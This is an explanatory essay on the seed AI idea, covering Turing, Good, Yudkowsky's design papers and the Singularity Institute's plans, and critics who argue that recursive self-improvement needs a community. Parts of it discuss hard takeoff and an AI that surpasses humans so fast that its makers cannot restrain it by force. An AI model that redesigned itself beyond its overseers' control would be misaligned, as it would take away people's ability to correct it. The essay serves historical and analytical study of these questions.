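# Seed AI and the argument that one agent cannot build something far smarter than its makers

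## What "seed AI" means and what is in dispute

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that starts out less capable than a person, then reaches and passes human intelligence by repeatedly redesigning itself. Its makers would only have to write a program good enough at programming to take the first steps. Writers call this process recursive self-improvement, meaning that each improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one. If the process ran fast enough and long enough to produce a system far more intelligent than humans, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

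Critics answer that no single mind, human or artificial, designs a much smarter one. They argue that communities of specialists in science and industry do that work, so a lone program would stall not far above its starting point. The seed AI proposal dates from the first years of computing, well before it had a name.

### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted a digital computer that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he first estimated how long it would take to program an adult mind directly. He thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years if they threw nothing away, so he wanted a quicker method.

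Turing's alternative was to program an imitation of a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a fairly short program would do. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so an experimenter would build a machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process with evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to heredity, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. The experimenter should be faster than nature, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.

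In this scheme the machine learns, but a human experimenter redesigns it. In the later idea of a seed AI, the machine also redesigns itself.

Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily, while the underlying rules stay fixed. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. A learning program of this sort can change much of its behaviour without changing the procedure by which it learns.

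Turing also came close to the present dispute in the same paper, when he compared minds to atomic piles. In a pile below a critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. Above that size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea put to them, while a few were supercritical and would turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and admitted that the comparison was meant to encourage belief and proved nothing.

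### Good's machine that designs machines

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, made the argument that nearly everyone since has started from. In Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the argument, including this condition.

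Good assumed that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine themselves, after learning more about the brain or about human thought, and he guessed that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Machines would then build the later ones. His argument is therefore about what happens after people have built the first machine, and it does not offer an easier way to build it.

Good compared the machine with any one man, but groups build most complicated machines. A machine that outdoes each engineer in a firm might still be less capable than the firm as a whole. Good's definition can perhaps be stretched to cover this case, since "far surpass" leaves plenty of room, but he did not argue the point, and much of the later criticism concerns the difference between surpassing any individual and surpassing a group.

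### Yudkowsky's definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, says he coined "seed AI" in 1998. The term was in use by that September, when Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced a half-finished design document with the alternative title "The Art of Seed AIs". He gave the clearest short definition a year later on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. He was replying to Rob Harris, another member, who had dismissed the fear that a seed AI might turn on humanity and had likened the idea to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code (the text of the program, as a programmer would write it) and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture, the overall arrangement of its parts. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence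 to redesign itself again, and so on.

Yudkowsky named two points at which he expected the process to stop. One was the limit of the available hardware, and the other was the intelligence needed to create "rapid infrastructure", his term for nanotechnology, or manufacture at the scale of molecules. An AI at the second point could presumably make better hardware for itself, so this point looks more like a change of method than an end. He did not list the possibility that the AI would lack the design skill to find its next improvement, which is where his critics expect the process to stop.

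The definition depends heavily on the word "understands". Harris, who had seen the term "seed AI" elsewhere and taken it for a flashy name for artificial life, asked how anyone would make a program understand. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, acknowledged that others might have reinvented the term with a different meaning, and pointed Harris to a chapter of his design document on how a program might represent, notice, understand and invent things. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a program that changed its own code at random and kept whatever worked would not be a seed AI.

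He also did not think that one person could write the seed. In a message of June 1999, *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, he said he needed massive hardware, volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a community of programmers with the will to do it. (The Singularity Institute later took up the project.) Both sides can therefore agree that a community would have to build the first version, but they disagree about who does the work after that.

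Sources differ on how intelligent a seed AI is at the start. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes a program of minimal intelligence that reaches the human level by rewriting itself many times. François Chollet, a prominent critic and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, described a seed AI that already slightly surpasses people in general problem-solving. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky accepted this as "more or less" what he had meant. He added that he would now rather discuss "capability gain", the broader question of how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. The low start is the bolder proposal, because the program has to keep improving itself through a long period in which its makers are still better programmers than it is.

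### What sets a seed AI apart from other programs

Another approach is to build a human-level machine directly. Its makers would have to bring it to that level themselves, by working out every ability that a human mind needs. The machine might then improve itself, as in Good's argument, but the plan does not depend on this. A seed AI requires less work from its makers but must do far more itself. If it cannot improve itself from a low level, the makers are left with only a weak AI. Either route can lead to an intelligence explosion, for which Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

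Seed AI is harder to distinguish from ordinary machine learning, because learning programs also improve without a programmer's help. A neural network contains many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the network's answers improve. People choose the network's layout and the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and training changes neither, much as Turing's underlying rules stay in place while the lesser ones change.

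Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels at which software can change itself. Self-modification changes only how the code looks, as when a virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Self-improvement tunes a program's parameters or settings, usually with quick early gains and then smaller ones, and rarely produces a fundamentally more capable algorithm. Recursive self-improvement repeatedly replaces the algorithm with a different and better one, and each new version is better at making its successor. Engineering a faster kind of memory would count as recursive self-improvement, but buying more memory would not, although it may well speed the program up.

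Yampolskiy also distinguishes direct recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes itself, from indirect forms, in which people and programs share the work. Seed AI is a direct form.

### Single agents, organisations and closed systems

In this dispute, a single agent is one program with one set of goals and one stock of knowledge, while an organisation is a group whose members divide the work and know different things. A chess game that Yudkowsky cites in the MIRI reply gives a human example of each. The single agent was Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world. The organisation was thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Kasparov won, so having more members is not enough for an organisation to beat a single agent, though choosing a chess move is a much smaller job than designing a mind.

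Yudkowsky puts little weight on the distinction between one agent and many. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he uses the word "agency" so as to include well-coordinated groups, and in 2017 he wrote that it matters little whether a computing system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaves from the outside as though it were pursuing coherent goals. The distinction matters more to a critic who thinks large advances come entirely from the division of labour.

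A closed system improves itself without new information or tools from outside. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, is a clear example. It had no record of human games to learn from, but after playing against itself for three days it was far stronger than any human player. It was a closed system only while it trained, since people had written the learning procedure beforehand, and it did not redesign that procedure. Yudkowsky does not regard it as a seed AI.

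Being a single agent is different from being closed, or cut off from the world, and writers on both sides sometimes confuse the two. A single agent that can read scientific papers, run experiments and buy equipment is not closed, while an organisation that worked only from what its members already knew would be closed without being single. Yudkowsky's definition requires a program to rewrite itself, but not to work cut off from the world. He says he knows of no major technical writer in the field who believes that problem-solving can go on independently of an environment.

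### Three claims that critics make

Objections to seed AI usually contain one or more of the following claims, often without a clear line between them.

(a) The impossibility claim: nothing can build something smarter than itself.

(b) The stalling claim: a lone builder can improve a little on itself, but the gains soon run out.

(c) The organisation argument: large gains are possible, but only for a community of builders.

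The impossibility claim is the most sweeping because, if it is true, a seed AI cannot complete even its first round of self-improvement. Yampolskiy says the fundamental open problem of the field is whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one.

Someone who makes the stalling claim accepts the first step but denies that the steps continue. Yampolskiy's example is a program that optimises other programs for speed. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The first two rounds together make it about 24 per cent faster, and later rounds add almost nothing. These numbers are only illustrative. More generally, suppose that each improvement leads to another one k times its size, much as neutrons produce more neutrons in Turing's atomic pile. If k is one half, a first gain of 10 units brings 5 more,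 then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. If k is 1 or more, the total has no ceiling.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates Good's argument as a series of generations, each of which creates a more intelligent one. Yampolskiy points out that such an explosion depends on the premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. The claim that self-improvement stalls denies this premise, at least for a builder working alone. Some critics go further and call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy".

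Supporters of the organisation argument, by contrast, think that people may well end up with machines much smarter than any person. But they deny that a single mind, human or artificial, could build such machines unaided. One supporter, J. Storrs Hall, argues in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that unlimited improvement requires a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

Chollet's case shows how easy it is to confuse the three claims. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he points out that billions of human brains have come and gone and that none of them, on its own, has designed an intelligence greater than itself. This is correct, but we would expect it equally if nothing could exceed its maker, if lone builders stalled early, or if the job needed a community, so it doesn't favour any one of the claims. Chollet's own conclusion is the organisation argument. He writes that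 "civilization as a whole" will create superhuman AI, and that the resulting AIs will be no more able than individual people are to develop something greater than themselves.

Refuting the impossibility claim therefore does not refute the stalling claim or the organisation argument. One counterexample is enough to refute the impossibility claim, and a programmer who loses at chess to her own program has one, at least for chess. But people who make the stalling claim can accept her program, because they allow a builder some gain and doubt only that the program could write a better one, and so on upward. Supporters of the organisation argument can accept it too, and already believe that enough builders with the right mix of knowledge can build something that far exceeds them.

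To answer the stalling claim, a defender of seed AI has to show that gains don't dwindle away from one redesign to the next. To answer the organisation argument, the defender has to show that one program can either make large gains without a community's division of labour or supply that division of labour by itself.

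## The case for a program that improves itself

Yudkowsky made the most detailed case for seed AI in a series of design papers between 1998 and 2002. The first, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, began as a reply to the philosopher Max More, who had challenged the claim that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond that level (Yudkowsky 1998). Yudkowsky had tried to list every principle that would affect how an AI develops, and realised that the list needed its own page. In May 2000 he announced a new version, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, declaring, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky 2000). *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* presented the most mature version of the design (Yudkowsky 2002).

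### Five levels of organisation

Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers had spent fifty years looking for one simple principle behind intelligence, as physicists look for one equation behind many phenomena. He expected intelligence to need many specialised, interdependent parts arranged in levels.

To show why levels matter, Yudkowsky imagined a team that wants a machine to add but does not know how a processor does it. The team stores each sum as a separate fact: 2 + 2 = 4, 21 + 16 = 37. For 32-digit binary numbers, the full list would have about 18 billion billion entries. A processor needs no list because it works one level lower, on the digits themselves. Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers had made the same mistake in much of their work, storing statements about the world but leaving out the machinery that lets a person find an answer by picturing the situation.

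His own design has five levels, each of which rests on the one before:

- Code and data structures, which correspond to neurons in a brain.
- Sensory modalities, such as sight. A visual modality detects edges, textures and depth, and can also run in reverse to form mental images. It holds no knowledge of particular things such as butterflies.
- Concepts, which the system forms by finding what a group of experiences have in common. Once it has the concept "red", it can apply it to an image of grass and imagine red grass.
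- Thoughts, which combine concepts into a new structure for a single occasion, as a sentence does.
- Deliberation, in which a sequence of thoughts explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

When Yudkowsky tried to picture a triangular light bulb, he saw a glass pyramid with smooth edges. In less than a second, his mind had turned the flat triangle into a solid shape and rounded its edges, which might otherwise cut someone. A program that stores "light bulb" as a bare label, linked to other labels, has nothing to combine in this way. He offered the example to introduce the idea of a concept, not as evidence for his theory.

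Design is a kind of deliberation, so a seed AI would improve itself by using deliberation, its highest level, to rework the lower ones. People can do this only in part. They can practise a skill or study how vision works, but they cannot rewrite the visual cortex.

The paper's weak point is that it describes what the parts would do but not how to build them, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. He also warned that five levels would not be enough unless they were the right five. The theory is therefore a list of requirements, and someone could accept them all and still doubt that a small group could meet them.

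### What the programmers supply first

People would write the code and the sensory modalities by hand. They might also write a few concepts to get the program started, but the program should replace these with its own as early as possible. Yudkowsky's reasons were that a program may be unable to modify a concept it could not have made, and that a ready-made concept lacks the related knowledge the program would have picked up while learning it.

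In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) listed the project's first goals in order. The programmers get each part of the program working alone, then make all the parts work together to produce one thought chosen in advance. They write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they delete it and place the program in a simulated world where the concept would be useful, to see whether the program forms the concept itself. Yudkowsky expected the general concept of "number" to be extremely hard. He guessed that a program partway along this path could learn to play noughts and crosses.

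From there Yudkowsky foresaw three stages. In the first, while the programmers are still working towards general intelligence, the program modifies itself only by unintelligent means, such as trying variations on its own rules of thumb. In the second, it applies its general intelligence to its own design, and in time rewrites itself in machine code. In the third, the programmers become teachers, and the program's skills, especially in design, rise to the human level. He expected this last stage to go fastest, even if it took more human effort in total, because advice would replace programming.

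### How the program's share of the work grows

The 2002 paper divides the growth of the AI's share of the work into finer stages. At first the AI does no more than an optimising compiler, a standard tool that translates a program into machine instructions and makes it run faster. It then comes to understand a handful of its own components and improves them, but the improvements are so small that they serve mainly as a measure of progress. Later it takes over a significant part of the programming, while people still supply almost all the creative advances. Eventually the AI and the people make the same kinds of improvement, although the people are better at it or have more time.

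Yudkowsky ended the list there. He said the next steps, in which the AI equals the programmers and then overtakes them, were obvious, and that researchers in the field generally treated the subject as taboo.

The AI's understanding of programs also has to grow. A compiler can change code without understanding its purpose. A more advanced AI would recognise that two pieces of code built in different ways do the same job. Later, it would invent new algorithms and test them against simple measures, such as how quickly it retrieves a memory. Finally, it would connect a line of its code with what makes it intelligent. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to invent an algorithm may still invent one worse than the programmers' version.

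The case depends on a later point, which Yudkowsky called open-ended self-improvement. At any moment an AI can see some possible improvements to itself. If it makes them all and is then intelligent enough to find sufficient new ones, it can go on without human help. If not, it stops until a programmer improves it. Yudkowsky compared the process to a row of dominoes, where the result depends less on how hard the first one falls than on how the others are placed. He admitted that no one knew where this point lay, or how fast progress would be after it. A supporter of the stalling claim can therefore accept every earlier step and still deny that this point is within reach.

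### Why it need not start at the human level

An optimising compiler is far less intelligent than a programmer, yet programmers have largely stopped tuning machine instructions by hand. A person may still do better on a short, critical piece of code, but the compiler does better elsewhere because it is fast, never gets bored and can put more work into each line than a person would. Yudkowsky expected a weak AI to be useful in the same way, at first by improving small parts of itself where the programmers had supplied a clear measure of success.

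But Yudkowsky did not believe that a program could start from almost nothing. The design starts with a complete but weak mind, much less capable than a person and much more capable than a compiler. The 2002 paper describes recursive self-improvement as a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". In a message of February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI, with 10 per cent for self-improvement and 10 per cent for making the result safe. The LessWrong wiki describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence, which leaves out most of that work.

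Some readers thought the idea circular because the program improves its ability to improve programs by using that same ability. Yudkowsky replied in July 1999 that this ability comes from several modules, such as one that analyses causes and one that combines parts into designs, and that these also serve other purposes. Improving the module that analyses causes therefore improves the program's reasoning in general. By contrast, a program that can only speed up code soon runs out of code to speed up, as in Yampolskiy's example of gains that shrink from 20 per cent to nothing. The reply answers the charge of circularity but leaves open whether the wider gains are large enough to keep the process going.

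Yudkowsky also argued that if people build an AI of roughly human ability, it would be "biological chauvinism" to insist that the AI could never learn to improve its own source code, since people had already solved that problem. Critics can answer that a team solved it. An AI equal to one programmer is equal to one member of the team and, according to the organisation argument, will get no further than that member would alone. To meet this objection, the defender needs the AI to have abilities that a single person lacks.

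### The advantages claimed over a human brain

Yudkowsky began with the advantages of humans, who have a vast store of evolved complexity and years of experience. Evolution has also put more work into the simpler parts of the brain than a programming team of reasonable size could put into a program. He also warned that the strengths of ordinary software might not carry over to a real AI, which would run on a computer in roughly the way a person runs on cells.

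#### Access to its own code

An AI could read and change its own program and record what each part does as it runs. People can think about their thoughts, but they can't inspect or change individual neurons. Yudkowsky wanted to add a sensory modality for code, so that the AI would perceive the structure of a program as directly as people perceive the shape of a chair. He compared human programmers to blind painters who fill in a picture one dot at a time, and thought that an AI with this sense might beat them at programming before it matched them in general intelligence.

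A program can have access to its code without understanding it. Yudkowsky accepted that a weak AI would understand only small parts of itself. His own design makes this problem worse, because most of the AI's knowledge lies in concepts it has learned, which no programmer wrote or labelled. In a neural network, the program may be short and clear, but the abilities depend on a huge number of parameters whose individual meaning is obscure. Such a system can change any parameter, but it may not be able to tell which change would help.

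#### Speed

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while by 2002 a chip could take billions of steps a second. At one billion steps a second, a chip completes five million steps in the time a neuron needs to fire once. The brain compensates by doing many things at once. It has about a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and a chip that handled one synapse per step at that speed would need more than a day to go through them all once. Yudkowsky therefore claimed the full speed advantage only for simple, routine reasoning. He thought an AI's whole mind might also run faster than a person's if it had enough hardware or an efficient enough design.

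Faster thinking shortens only some parts of research. If experiments and other delays take up a fifth of a project, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only five times faster. Faster thinking helps most when the AI can test an idea by running a short program, and least when the test requires training a large system or building a machine.

#### Added hardware

A program can move to a larger computer, whereas a brain cannot grow beyond a certain size and loses neurons with age. Yudkowsky cited the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's estimate that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, grew sixfold relative to that of other primates during the five million years of human evolution. At the time Yudkowsky was writing, the computing power available for a given price doubled about every 18 months, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years. A project with an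 impressive result might not have to wait, because new funding could buy it hundreds of times as much hardware at once.

In 2002 he conceded that the brain had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer. His measure counts each synaptic signal as one operation, so a hundred trillion synapses signalling 200 times a second perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. The largest supercomputers passed that figure in the 2010s, so the concession no longer holds by that measure.

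More hardware helps a program only if its design can use it. The growth of the human brain came with wiring that could use the extra tissue. Yudkowsky wrote that a program that improves itself by simple search has to multiply its computing power for each further step of the same size. If looking one move further ahead takes ten times the work, for example, a sixfold increase in computing power is not enough to look even one move further.

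#### Exact copying

A computer can save the complete state of a program and restore it without error. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon emphasized this more than Yudkowsky had in 2002. Their paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) lists duplicability among the main advantages of a digital mind. Once one AI has a skill, anyone with spare hardware can run a copy with the same skill, whereas each new human expert takes decades to raise and train. Copying also makes self-modification less dangerous. Unlike a brain surgeon, an AI can try a change on a copy first and discard the copy if it does worse than the original.

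The comparison requires a good test. A copy's speed is easy to measure, but its judgment is much harder to assess, and a change that raises its score on one task may damage abilities that nobody thought to check. Identical copies also know the same things, which limits what they can teach one another, though whether they can still work as a team is a separate question.

### Why rewriting oneself differs from education or better tools

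People have long used improvements to make further improvements. Schools train better teachers, and engineers use computers to design better computers. These feedback loops have not produced an intelligence explosion, so a defender of seed AI has to explain why a program that improves itself would produce one.

Yudkowsky distinguished between what makes the improvements and what gets improved. When people accumulate knowledge, each discovery makes the next one easier, but the brains that make the discoveries stay the same. He called this weak self-improvement. Human evolution is also weak in this sense, because natural selection produced larger and larger brains without becoming a better designer. Self-improvement is strong when the improvements change the improver. A seed AI that finds a better way to reason will use it to search for its next improvement.

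A program that improves itself could progress much faster than people whose brains stay the same. Suppose that a community of such people doubles its knowledge every ten years, so that ten doublings take a century. If each doubling also made the improver twice as fast, the next would take half as long. The doublings would then take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, and all ten would fit into less than 20 years. These numbers are invented, and a poor improver could just as well take longer over each step than people would. Yudkowsky stressed that the history of human knowledge sets neither a minimum speed for the early stages of a seed AI nor a maximum for the later ones.

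The distinction between ordinary tools and a program that can rewrite itself was central to Yudkowsky's side of his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson, an economist who thought a sudden takeover by one project very unlikely, described an imaginary company called UberTool, which planned to cut its costs so far that it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains or human brains. He thought that a self-rewriting program would meet this standard and that ordinary tools would not. A school changes what its pupils know and how they approach a problem, but not the basic workings of their memory and attention. A better text editor helps a programmer write the next editor,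 but only with the typing, which is not the hard part.

But the improver behind modern technology was probably never a single, unchanging brain. A scientist today works with mathematics, instruments and colleagues that did not exist a thousand years ago, and together they form a much better system for making discoveries. If we count the whole community as the improver, human history already contains a strong form of self-improvement, which has been rapid but not explosive. Yudkowsky can reply that the brain remained the slowest part throughout, and that an AI could be the first system to improve that part directly. The two sides disagree about whether progress so far has been limited by the quality of individual minds or by the size and organisation of the group.

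### The gap between chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that better minds matter more than larger groups. People and chimpanzees share a common ancestor and the same general brain plan. The sixfold growth of the prefrontal cortex is large for a single organ but small compared with the difference in results, since only people have science and cities. So a modest change in brain design can apparently have an enormous effect on what a species can do.

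Natural selection produced the human mind from that of an ancestral ape, even though it cannot plan ahead or make two changes that are useful together but harmful separately. An AI that understood its own design could make both changes at once. Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that a better designer than natural selection would be unable to go further. He argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the upper limit on intelligence were exactly the level of the first species able to ask where that limit lies. He therefore expected AI to spend little time near the human level before surpassing it.

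He also argued that people solve hard problems in groups because they cannot build one big human to solve them. Six people have a fair advantage over one, he wrote, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. An AI that could add hardware to a single mind might not need to divide itself into a group. This is his most direct answer to the organisation argument, although he wrote it in 2002, before the critics discussed here had published their arguments.

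Yudkowsky's comparison leaves out that the one person's advantage comes largely from the accumulated work of other people. A person who had grown up alone among chimpanzees would have no language and would know only as much about tools as one lifetime can teach. Yudkowsky's own dates support this objection. He put the origin of modern humans 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, and for most of that time people with brains like ours had neither farms nor writing. The change in the brain made civilisation possible, but much of its effect came later, from the community.

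Defenders of seed AI have a good reply to part of this objection. Chimpanzees that live surrounded by human culture do not learn engineering. A mind needs a certain quality to use what others have learned, and one that used the world's libraries much better than any person does might gain a great deal from them.

That reply does not establish that a second jump is possible. Yudkowsky himself described modern humans as the first species over the minimum line for rapid cultural growth. If crossing that line produced the huge effect, that change may happen only once, and an AI that learns from human writing is already past that line. Natural selection also had not optimized the ancestral ape's mind for science or engineering, so that mind may have been unusually easy to improve for those purposes. The human case shows that small changes to a mind can have vast effects, but a single case is little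 evidence of how often they do.

### The Singularity Institute's plan to build one

Yudkowsky intended to build the program, but at first he thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic level of funding (*The Plan to Singularity*, 1999). He planned for volunteers around the world to develop the basic design as open-source software. A new industry based on it would sell AI as a tool that made programming cheaper, and would pay for much of the further work. A non-profit institute would fund the first prototype with one or two full-time developers and might later employ a couple of dozen people. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology weapons would otherwise come first.

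The Singularity Institute began in July 2000. By April 2001, much of the plan was obsolete, according to a note at its head. A private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, without open-source development and perhaps without the industry. According to the note, the change came largely from a better understanding of seed AI, gained from the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. With that understanding, a project might succeed with fewer resources. The original strategy remained as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

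Yudkowsky also doubted that the work could be divided well. In a July 2001 message, he wrote that coding an AI would take continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team. Only parts that the team could isolate and define clearly could go to a loosely attached programmer. On this view, a large group of specialists would be of limited use because few would understand the whole. The organisation argument, by contrast, depends on the work dividing well. Neither the note nor the message reports a working program that could have settled this, so the confidence in a small team came from theory.

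Meanwhile, the institute was giving more of its attention to another problem, how to design an AI whose actions help people and do not harm them. Yudkowsky (2001) addresses it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length study published that June. He assumes that an AI might go far beyond the human level very quickly and that its makers cannot count on restraining it by force, so they would have to get its goals right beforehand.

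This requirement made it hard to start building. In the milestones message of August 2001, Yudkowsky discussed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself well past human intelligence with little further human help. He thought one would probably begin well before the AI equalled a person, but for safety he wanted the team to allow for one even during the first stage of construction. He knew of several things that should be enough to start a takeoff, but could not tell which of them were necessary. The work on the AI's goals therefore had to be complete before the takeoff began, and no one could reliably predict when that would be.

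The institute was also short of money. At the end of the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he would try to build the AI as soon as the institute found funding, and he told its donors that it needed many more of them. Two years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) was still working out what goal a friendly AI should have. He jokingly predicted that the text would not become badly out of date until late June, then added that this had happened in two days. A team that wants to finish its theory of goals before it builds anything can't start while the theory is changing that fast.

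The institute's documents from these years therefore suggest that it moved from building to theory because it lacked money and came to believe that a seed AI with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe. The second reason probably mattered more in the long run, because money alone would not have removed it. The institute later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its old aim remained longest in other people's descriptions of it. In September 2021, an editor marked the *Seed AI* page on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, as out of date because it still described the institute as trying to build a seed AI.

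The institute never completed a seed AI, so its history does not show whether the design would have stalled. It stopped trying to build one partly because its founder took seriously the possibility that a small team would succeed too early, not because it had accepted the organisation argument.

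## The case that only a community can build something much smarter

In Yudkowsky's comparison, one person outdoes six chimpanzees because the person has a better brain. Several critics think the person's advantage comes mostly from other people, and they expect the same to hold for machines. They include the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, the programmer and data-compression specialist Matt Mahoney, Chollet, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, and Hanson. Their conclusions differ. Hall, for example, believes that unlimited self-improvement is possible but requires a community.

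### Why learning programs run out of steam

Hall reports that by 2007 many people in AI and cognitive science accepted the charge of a "bootstrap fallacy." Their evidence was fifty years of learning programs that had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Hall asked whether every possible program had this limit or only the ones people had tried.

Hall called a learner "universal" if it can improve itself without limit. The word comes from the theory of computation, where a machine with a few basic abilities can run any program that any other computer can run. He asked whether learning has a similar threshold. Building an AI equal to a person would not by itself mean that people are above the threshold, because that AI could build another as good as itself, and so on, without any of them being better than the first. Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the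 same program would run a thousand times faster on hardware of the same price and read a book in a second. But it might still stop learning at the same point as a slow copy.

Some of the evidence against universal learners comes from animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species is limited in the ideas it can form. People learn far more, but they also pass through set phases, such as the years in which a child picks up language, and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world. No known mind improves itself without limit, so this form of the stalling claim puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a machine could. The argument has less force against a seed AI, because a seed AI could rewrite its own mind and no animal can.

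The history of AI research supports the stalling claim more directly. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference listed self-improvement among seven topics to study. In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the conference's organisers, proposed the Advice Taker, which led to important work on logic and planning but never learned in the general way he had hoped. Hall found that later programs either learned from experience within one narrow area or were general only because programmers had supplied the knowledge. Even EURISKO, which came close to the kind of learning researchers wanted, eventually stalled.

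Believers in the bootstrap fallacy infer from this record that the next program will stall too. Hall objected that they were generalising from brains and programs below the threshold to all possible ones. The pattern he described has also changed since he wrote. Large language models learn from examples and work across many subjects, although people still design them and set up their training.

A more theoretical argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a learner needs to generalize beyond its data. Suppose a program is given the numbers 2, 4 and 8 and must predict the next one. If it assumes that each number is a fixed multiple of the last, it predicts 16. If it assumes that the gaps grow by a steady amount, it predicts 14. Both answers fit the data, so a program with no assumptions has no reason to prefer either. Strong assumptions speed up learning when they are true, but when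 they are false, the program may settle on a solution that beats every small variation and miss a much better one further away. On this view, any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn. That supports the stalling claim, but only for a learner that cannot change its own assumptions.

### What a community of scientists adds

Hall rejected the general conclusion, partly because of evolution. Evolution searches among possible organisms, and every new structure multiplies the possibilities, so the search should have stalled at single-celled life. Because it continued, Hall inferred that some method keeps such a search manageable, and he thought programmers might be able to adapt it. He also cited Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal method of prediction that finds any regularity in its data. No computer can carry out the full method, but Hall saw no barrier to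 ever closer approximations.

Hall found the example of science most convincing. Slow memory, old age and death limit what one person can learn, but the scientific community outlives its members, and he could see no upper bound on what it might learn in the long run. He argued that engineers who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could also build one that does the work of the whole community. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible and that science is already an example of it. His limit therefore applies to a lone agent, not to self-improvement in general.

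The claim that science has no upper bound is the weakest part of this argument. Science has progressed steadily over the past few centuries, but the number of scientists, their funding and their instruments have also grown enormously. We can't infer from that progress what would happen if the community stopped growing, or whether science has a limit it hasn't yet reached.

Hall also used the idea of a community to answer the argument from inductive bias. A single scientist often starts from the wrong assumptions and never gets past them, but a community contains people with many different assumptions, some of which may fit the problem. Hall's example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents drift and had to work against the orthodoxy of his field.

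Suppose that a problem can be solved only by an approach that one researcher in a hundred would take. A lone researcher has a 1 per cent chance of success. If two hundred researchers choose their approaches independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 per cent. If all two hundred had the same teacher and take the same approach, the chance falls back to 1 per cent. The benefit therefore comes from the differences between the researchers, not from their number alone.

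Hall was less certain about the lone agent than his conclusion suggests. He thought the average person might fall just short of universality, while a research scientist, with an IQ of about 140, might be above it. He supported this by noting that roughly 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers, though the match is loose because only about 0.4 per cent of people score 140 or more on the usual scale. When he asked whether a fast AI with an IQ of 140 or 200 could take off by itself, he replied by asking whether it might become so set in its ways that it got stuck, as individual scientists do. He also allowed that something more elegant than a community might do the same job.

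Even so, Hall concluded that AIs must first advance from ordinary human ability to that of research scientists, and that a community of them must exist before improvement can compound without limit. He expected this to slow any takeoff, because a scientific community needs time to develop a theory and engineers need more time to turn it into working software. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was then one of the weakest parts of the field. Programming has since become one of AI's strongest skills, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay.

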